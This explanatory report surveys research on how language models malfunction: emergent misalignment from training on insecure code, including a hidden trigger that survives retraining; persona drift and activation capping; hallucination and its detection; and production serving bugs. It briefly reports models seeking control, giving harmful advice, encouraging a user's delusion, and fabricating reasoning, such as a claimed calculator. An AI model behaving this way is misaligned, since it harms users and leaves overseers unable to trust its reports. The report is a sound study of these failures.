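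*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, researchers had found the effect in many model families and with several training methods, but disagreed about whether it comes from a hidden character, the intention implied by the data, or the training process itself. The resulting behavior also depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations. Some training data affects only certain models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, insecure code has this effect only on versions specialized for programming.

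Further training can easily reverse most of the visible change, but some misalignment can remain. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. After all 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they were told to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the original programming tasks, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

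The hidden effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of examples from the start. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation looked normal on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked for a Python string. Schulz and Scheuber's test of starting a new conversation can therefore reveal a change in the weights but can't rule one out, because the opening question may not trigger it.

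Steering can also counteract the training without removing it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 20.8–24.2%, depending on the method. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the training's full effect should return when it stops.

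### How a conversation moves a model out of character

A long conversation can change how a model behaves, even when no one alters the model itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured what happens inside the model when this occurs, in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each character, they collected 1,200 answers and averaged the model's internal activity over those in which it took on the part. They also averaged its activity when it answered as the helpful assistant its developers had trained it to be. They then subtracted the characters' average from the assistant's to get a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis.

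A model's position on this axis shows how closely its current activity resembles its activity when it plays the assistant. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are near the assistant's end, while ghost and bard are far from it. When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant, the models more often claimed human names and life stories. With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

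To study persona drift, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona when the user wanted help with programming or writing. They moved far from it when the user talked about emotional problems as if to a therapist, or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. In one conversation with a user who believed he was awakening the AI, Qwen was cautious at first but ended by assuring him, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real."

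Across all the characters, a model's distance from the assistant on the axis correlated moderately with harmful answers in the next turn (0.39 to 0.52), and models close to the assistant seldom gave any. However, distance is not itself a measure of harm. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon is more likely to help with a harmful request.

A model that has drifted mostly does not seem to be stuck. The content of a user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message pushed the model a step further from wherever it already was, the message should have predicted the step better than the position. A model's apparent slow drift out of character may therefore be largely due to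 the user's messages becoming more personal. However, those messages depend on the model's earlier replies, so the conversation can still form a loop, like the answers in the symptom experiment.

Models can also return to normal without special treatment. In another conversation, Qwen had been playing a dealer in inside information. When the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, Qwen's activity gradually moved back into the assistant's range. It had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but now refused the next one about half the time.

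Lu and colleagues prevented much of the drift with activation capping, which, despite the name, sets a minimum. If *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* the direction of the axis with a length of 1, and τ the lowest position allowed, the program replaces *h* with

h − v × min(position of h on the axis − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the program adds 3 units in the assistant's direction, which brings the position up to 5. The researchers set τ near the assistant's average position and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that asked the models to play harmful characters, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers also applied capping while replaying the conversation about awakening the AI, and Qwen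 answered cautiously and did not encourage the user's beliefs.

Capping shows that activity along the axis contributes to the harmful answers, but it doesn't show that the model represents its character along this one axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) measures movement along a similar axis, but treats it as one possible scale rather than the unique direction of the assistant. Lu and colleagues note that they used simulated users and that none of their three models was among the most advanced.

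### Does drift happen during ordinary work?

Programming kept the models in character in these short conversations, but real programming sessions can last for hours. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long work sessions between people and AI agents, most of them in programming. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

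A model asked for its favourite programming language tended to reply that it had no preferences after filler, but was more likely to name Python after a real session. Of 23 models tested on one long session, 17 moved at least 0.3 points away from the usual assistant style on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift usually appeared by the first measurement and did not grow over the session. When the program replaced the earlier parts of a session with a summary, the average shift hardly changed, but one reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual style in nearly every model.

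An opinion about Python is not a psychiatric symptom. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the models were probably adapting to the style of real work rather than gradually losing their character. The size of the shift also depended on which language model scored the answers. Averaged over all 57 sessions, it was 0.165 points according to the main scorer, but close to zero when the researchers combined the scores from two models. A test of newer models in September 2026 found a large shift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6, so the cause is not common to all advanced models.

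Drift may be more extreme when no human is present to change the subject. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. The paper connects persona drift with the recurring patterns that such conversations settle into, because without a person, a model may revert to whatever character its training reinforced most.

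### What lasts, and what brings a model back

| Route | What it alters | How long the change lasts | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Internal activity | Directly, only while the steering continues; indirectly, as long as the model keeps reading the abnormal text it produced | Stopping the steering and removing that text |
| Training | Weights | Across all later conversations, sometimes only in particular contexts | More training, often incompletely; steering can partly suppress it |
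| Conversation | Context, and through it the internal activity | While the text continues to influence the replies | A new conversation, and often ordinary requests or a short reminder |

Training is the only one of the three that leaves an abnormal state in the model itself. The other two can still cause trouble for hours if the model keeps reading its own output. An AI agent that saves notes for later sessions could also carry the problem into a fresh conversation, and engineers would then need to delete the notes rather than retrain the model.

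In network theory, a system is stuck if it stays in an abnormal state under conditions that would not have put it there, so a long-lasting state is not necessarily a stuck one. The symptom experiment meets this standard if the model and its transcript count as one system, since the symptoms continued without steering. Ordinary persona drift mostly does not, because the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. For training, the nearest thing to a test is the work of Dubiński and colleagues, in which 10,000 ordinary examples did not quite erase the effect of 6,000 insecure ones. But the two sets differed in content as well as number, so a fair test would need to measure how strongly each kind of example changes the weights.

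## What goes wrong inside a model when it makes things up?

A language model can confidently state something false even if no one has lesioned it, steered it or given it harmful training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

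The two common names for such an answer, hallucination and confabulation, suggest different ideas of what has gone wrong.

### Hallucination, confabulation or neither?

A model that invents a birthday hasn't perceived anything, so it isn't hallucinating in the clinical sense. At most, its error loosely parallels the strong-prior account of hearing voices, in which expectation also fills in for missing evidence. Kalai and colleagues use the word "hallucination" but note that the model's error differs fundamentally from the human experience.

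Confabulation looks more like what a model does when it makes things up. A man with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, might describe going to the shops yesterday when he has not left the ward for weeks. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), such stories fill gaps in memory, usually fit the person's life, and seem true to the person telling them.

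People also confabulate reasons for what they do. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient who had had this surgery a chicken's claw and a snowy scene, so that each half of his brain saw only one. When he had to choose matching pictures, one hand pointed to a chicken and the other to a shovel. The half that controlled his speech had seen only the claw. When they asked him about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

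The word "confabulation" arguably suits language models because a model's fabricated answer, like a patient's, fills a gap fluently, without intent to deceive or any sign of doubt. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a more accurate metaphor could help researchers and the public understand these systems better. In an example from *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article for infectious disease specialists, GPT-3.5 wrote a tidy treatment plan for a patient with HIV and a fungal infection around the brain. The plan recommended starting HIV drugs immediately, which a randomized trial had found to increase deaths.

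The argument against comparing these errors to clinical confabulation is that confabulation results from a breakdown. The patient has lost memories, or can no longer check where a memory came from or when the event happened. A model that invents a birthday may be working as its training shaped it to. The patient also believes his story, while people disagree about whether a model believes anything.

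Memory researchers disagree about the definition too. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (2016) argues that a confabulation need not be false, because the same faulty process can produce a true statement by luck. Likewise, if DeepSeek had happened to guess the right date, that answer would have been as baseless as the other three.

AI researchers have made the word more confusing by using it in nearly opposite ways, even in two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for arbitrary errors, where the answer changes for no relevant reason. For example, a model sometimes gives the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for confident errors that no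 rewording of the question corrects. Under that definition, the sotorasib error is instead a "semantic illusion", a term from the psychology of questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark.

Because of this conflict, "confabulation" tells a reader little about a model unless the writer defines it.

### Why guessing pays

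In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays don't, so it has to memorize them one by one.

Suppose a model's training text contains 100 statements of birthdays, 20 of which are about people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate then implies that about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind would be about people whose birthdays were not in the training text. A model that imitates the training text faithfully will produce about the same share of statements about such people. It has learned that a date belongs there but not which one, so nearly all of these dates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of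 the birthday facts appear only once in its training text, even if that text contains no errors.

Their more general argument is that producing true statements is harder than recognizing them. To test recognition, they give the model an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. It accepts a statement if it assigns it a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Then

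error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − miscalibration

Miscalibration is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the text. One person's unknown birthday has one true date and 364 false ones. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all, including the true one. True statements are half the mix, so its misjudgement rate is 0.5. Its miscalibration is 0 because it accepts no statements. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date would be wrong.

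This result applies to models that imitate their training text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, and later training could in principle teach a model to say this when it lacks the facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance.

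They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average, while one that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2.

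The same researchers tested this idea on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature in 2026. As a safeguard, they had each model answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline to answer when its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a ranking by accuracy would have favoured the version that made more false statements. When the researchers subtracted a point for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When they stated the scoring rule in the questions, the safeguard improved all four models' scores, even with no penalty for errors.

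This is good evidence that ordinary scoring penalizes a change that makes models more honest, but it doesn't show how much of the problem such scoring has caused. To find out, someone would have to train copies of the same model under different scoring rules.

Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that models often guess when they could have expressed doubt. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked each one in many wordings. When the instructions only asked for an answer, the model never answered correctly or expressed doubt on 36% of these questions. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed the model to say it didn't know, the figure fell to 4%. The drop is large, but a single expression of doubt in any of the conditions was enough to remove a question from this group.

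*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a further cause that is compatible with this one. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The paper also describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' work, says that fabricated answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Both claims can be true, since a model that declines fails to match the truth without fabricating anything.

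Missing knowledge only partly explains errors in long answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long factual answers from models of various sizes. In one set, the smallest Qwen3 model got about 63% of its claims wrong at the start of an answer, compared with 11% for the largest. By the end, the error rate had risen by a relative 14% or so in the small model and 153% in the large one, which implies final error rates of about 72% and 28%. The larger model therefore remained much more accurate, although Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable.

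Errors lead to further errors. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. The effect persisted in answers that contained both true and false claims, so harder topics don't fully explain it. Sentences that follow a false claim tend to build on it. Chakrabarti reduced later errors by 35–74% by adjusting the model's choice of words when it diverged from a stronger model. This supports the idea that one error leads to the next, but it doesn't show that a model could stop the process without outside help.

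### When a name seems familiar

If pretraining leaves a model inclined to guess, something else must make it sometimes decline to answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They used a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognizable idea. They could then see which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced an answer.

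The model apologized and declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Some features promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default whenever a user asked the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names, such as Batkin's, strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for a known person and a known answer suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

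The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a word suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism seems to explain an error that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper. The model had apparently recognized Karpathy's name and answered as if it also had information about his papers. Several of the "known answer" features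 were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

The best reason to compare fabricated answers with confabulation is that in both, a check that should have stopped the answer failed. But the model's check relies on whether a name is familiar, which is a reasonable but imperfect sign that the model has information about the person, so it can fail even when every part is working normally.

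The Anthropic researchers conclude that their tracing found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work were often much stronger than the model's normal activity. However, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) provide independent support for the general idea in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They found directions in other models' activity that indicate whether the model recognizes a person or thing.

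### Can a few neurons reveal a fabricated answer?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the fault at a smaller scale, in individual neurons, the single units of a language model's feed-forward networks. They had each model answer each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the key words of its answer. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize wrong answers from these measurements, using as few neurons as possible.

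The classifier needed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, which the researchers called H-Neurons. They compared it with classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Half of the answers in each test were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | Trivia: H-Neurons | Trivia: random | Invented things: H-Neurons | Invented things: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
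| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

Some questions were about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that doesn't exist. The H-Neurons usually predicted false answers to these questions well too, but they failed in Llama-3.1-8B.

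Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by a factor between 0 and 3. Higher activity generally made the models more compliant. They more often accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and complied with harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance and suggest that fabrication is one form of it, in which the model supplies an answer because the user wants one. The neurons also predicted errors in the original pretrained models, so the pattern does not come from later training.

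In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the work on two 4-billion-parameter models in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They confirmed that the activity of a few neurons can predict false answers. The classifier for Gemma 3 4B scored a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one 81% of the time on trivia and 97% of the time on biomedical questions.

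Cavus and colleagues also found that silencing the neurons had a small but statistically significant effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they silenced the same number of random neurons in the same layers. This drop doesn't rule out that the neurons cause false answers, because the scoring counted refusals as errors and would have missed a change from false answers to refusals. The researchers didn't test the model's other abilities, and slight general damage could explain the decline.

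They mainly object to the idea that the fault lies in these particular neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with others that the method had left out. The method penalizes a classifier for relying on many neurons, so if two neurons always rise and fall together, it tends to keep one and drop the other, even if only the dropped one influences the answer. Small chance variations in the data can determine which one it keeps.

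The selected neurons also changed when the researchers resampled the data. They measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in at least one. Two selections of ten that share seven neurons would score 7/13, or 0.54. The average scores were between 0.45 and 0.69, below the 0.7 they suggest as a minimum. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, although one recurred across two sets and both models.

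A neuron can also predict a fault because it responds to the fault's effects, just as a fever can signal an infection without causing it. A successful intervention does not prove where the fault is either, because tripling a neuron's activity, like a lesion, can disrupt the rest of the model. To locate the fault, researchers would need to show that changing certain neurons prevents fabricated answers while leaving correct answers and other abilities intact, and that changing neurons that are only correlated with the fault works less well. Cavus and colleagues propose this last comparison but have not yet made it.

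### Asking the same question ten times

Researchers can detect many fabricated answers without knowing where they come from. Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree in meaning. Another language model, or a purpose-built program, groups two answers together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.

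The measure is called semantic entropy. In its simplest form, as *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, it is

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of the answers in each group. If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, which add up to 1.03. The unit is the nat, which simply means that the formula uses natural logarithms.

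| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All the same and correct | 0 | No problem |
| All the same and wrong | 0 | No problem, which is a mistake |
| Groups of 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 | Unreliable |
| All different | 2.30 | Very unreliable |

The method therefore catches arbitrary errors but misses consistent ones, such as a common misconception the model learned from its training text, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The score also applies to the question rather than to any single answer, so the group of five in the third row may well be correct.

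Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that treated every difference in wording as a difference in meaning. Since the wrong answers included consistent errors, which the method cannot detect, this suggests that many of the models' errors were arbitrary. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

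Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer those questions again. But Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. After a model makes one error, its later errors may become more consistent and therefore harder to detect.

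Newer methods are meant to reduce the computation needed for detection or to catch errors that semantic entropy misses. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity, without generating many answers, and similar probes for long texts. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (April 2026) still relies on disagreement between repeated answers, so it should also have difficulty with errors that the model repeats consistently.

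Kim and colleagues retested 14 published methods, some for detecting errors and some for correcting them. Many detectors gave their highest scores to answers in which the model had already expressed doubt, where a warning is least useful. When models were allowed to say they didn't know, detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining persistent errors. Detectors that used the model's internal activity did better on persistent errors than those that relied on what the model wrote.

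The type of error also affects the remedy. If a different wording produces the right answer, the model probably has the information and needs a better prompt or a consistency check, though the answer could have been a lucky guess. If no wording helps, the model may need an outside source. But methods that supplied outside information corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors, perhaps because they often failed to supply the missing fact.

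### Do models make up their explanations too?

Asking a language model why it gave a false answer may not reveal the cause, because the model may explain its answer without knowing the real reason, just as the split-brain patient explained the shovel.

The Anthropic researchers who traced the Karpathy error also compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal activity. For the square root of 0.64, the steps the model wrote matched the steps they could trace. For the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the trace suggested that it had guessed. When the user proposed an answer, the model chose intermediate steps that would lead to it.

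The model also gave a wrong account of how it did a simple sum. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the total, working out the last digit separately, and combining the two. When asked how, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 and carry the 1. This is similar to the split-brain case, because the model gave a plausible but false explanation of how it reached a correct answer. It had probably learned the explanation from people's descriptions of addition.

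These examples don't show that all such explanations are false. To test whether a model can ever report its own state, a researcher needs to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researchers added the activity pattern for a known concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Models sometimes detected the change and named the concept correctly, but Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, did so only about 20% of the time, even at the most favourable settings.

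In another experiment, the researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. It usually said the word was an accident. When the researchers had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it sometimes gave a reason. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which someone reading only the text could not have seen. But the researchers had planted that state, so the reason the model gave was still made up.

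## When a deployed model talks nonsense, do the symptoms reveal the fault?

A chatbot's explanation of its own error may be made up, so engineers who want to know why it has started talking nonsense have to work largely from its output, much as clinicians work from a patient's speech. In a few incidents the company later published the cause, so we can check whether the output pointed to the right fault.

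A deployed model's replies depend on ordinary software as well as the weights, the context and the random draw. Serving software sends each request to one of many computers, runs the calculations there and draws the tokens. In most products, another program assembles the context. It adds the company's instructions and controls how much of the earlier conversation is included. Either program can fail while the weights stay the same.

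### Word salad in ChatGPT

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users strings of words that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the company opened an investigation at 11:40 pm, identified the problem seven minutes later and declared the service normal at 7:14 the next morning. It does not give the share of users affected.

The cause was an update meant to improve the service. A language model's vocabulary is a numbered list of tokens, and the model writes an answer by choosing one number at a time. OpenAI explains that the model chose slightly wrong numbers because some of the routines that do its arithmetic gave incorrect results on certain configurations of GPUs, the chips that run it.

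If we take that explanation literally, a small error is enough to produce nonsense, because words with neighbouring numbers on the list need not have related meanings. If "spoon" were number 4,812, number 4,813 might be "Tuesday". Hinton and Shallice's damaged reading network, by contrast, tended to confuse similar words.

The output was obviously wrong, which probably helps explain the quick diagnosis. But obvious symptoms don't always reveal the cause. In August 2026, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok received replies such as "people stable stage right professional on steel". According to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), the problem appeared in a version called Grok Lite as early as 19 August, and some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page. The company's status page showed no incident, and the news site TechCrunch could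 not reproduce the problem.

Grok's official account called the chatbot's incoherent output a "rare temporary generation glitch". McKay (2026), in *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, compares asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning to asking a dog to do math. A very high temperature or pruning in a model's middle layers can also produce incoherent text, so the close resemblance between Grok's output and ChatGPT's does not show that they had the same kind of fault.

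### Three bugs at once in Claude

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's model Claude complained that its answers had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that developers shared examples of broken or contradictory output, and that some people suspected Anthropic of limiting the model or quietly replacing it. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the software that serves the model.

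The first began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a context of 1 million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and was below 0.0004% on Google's.

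Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

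The third bug removed good tokens instead of adding bad ones. Before the serving software draws a token, it discards the unlikely ones, typically keeping the most probable tokens that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. On TPUs, it found these with a fast, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. But a bug in the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most likely token. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

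A mismatch in precision had caused a similar error earlier. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, 16-bit numbers of this type are about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4005 round to the same value, while 32-bit numbers keep them distinct. Different parts of the software could therefore produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed it on 26 August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the bug in the approximate method.

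Invented probabilities for the word after "She stirred her coffee with a" show how the last two bugs differ from a raised temperature:

| Next token | Normal | Temperature of 2 | Rare token made probable | Best token dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spoon | 90% | 68% | 45% | 0% |
| stick | 7% | 19% | 3.5% | 70% |
| pencil | 3% | 12% | 1.5% | 30% |
| a Thai word | 0.01% | 0.7% | 50% | 0.1% |

All three changes make unsuitable words more likely, so a reader could describe any of them as noise. The two bugs also change the ranking of tokens by probability, which a higher temperature does not.

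### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's statement that its evaluations missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Rare errors also have little effect on an average. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall score falls to 79.8%. Nobody would notice such a small drop in a test of 1,000 questions, where chance alone typically moves the score by more than a percentage point. Yet a user whose whole conversation went to the wrong server would see twice as many errors as usual.

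Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. The company had no reliable way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, engineers didn't immediately link the two.

On 9 September, Anthropic reported in *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, that it had resolved two problems and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it said it had identified the root causes and put mitigations in place, and on 17 September it closed the incident. According to the record, detailed reports from users helped the company find the bugs.

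### A programming agent that lost its reasons

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 also had three causes, but this time the serving software was working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to two deliberate changes and one bug in the product around the model.

The bug most resembles lost context. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later work out why it made a particular change to the code. Anthropic also stores the processed conversation for a while, which makes the next request cheaper. If the user is away for more than an hour, the stored copy expires and the whole conversation has to be processed again. InfoQ (2026) reports an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which reprocessing a conversation of 900,000 tokens would use up a significant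 part of the user's allowance.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. It was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour, but it deleted reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the reasoning for the current step disappeared too. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

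Users noticed that the model forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Some also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because each deletion changed the conversation and made the stored copy useless. The complaint about usage limits may have been the better clue, since it pointed to the storage system, while forgetfulness could have had almost any cause.

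Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug, and fixed it on 10 April. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

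The two deliberate changes were simpler:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made the model's code worse. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

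The instruction arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so users who noticed worse code could easily have blamed the model, although Opus 4.6 showed the same 3% drop with the instruction. Willison (2026) says the models themselves did not cause the problems. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that any of the three changes affected.

### Broken tools

An agent can also seem to get worse because the programs it uses have stopped working properly. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several smaller faults but no single large one. The team also blamed changes in behavior encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the agent can continue.

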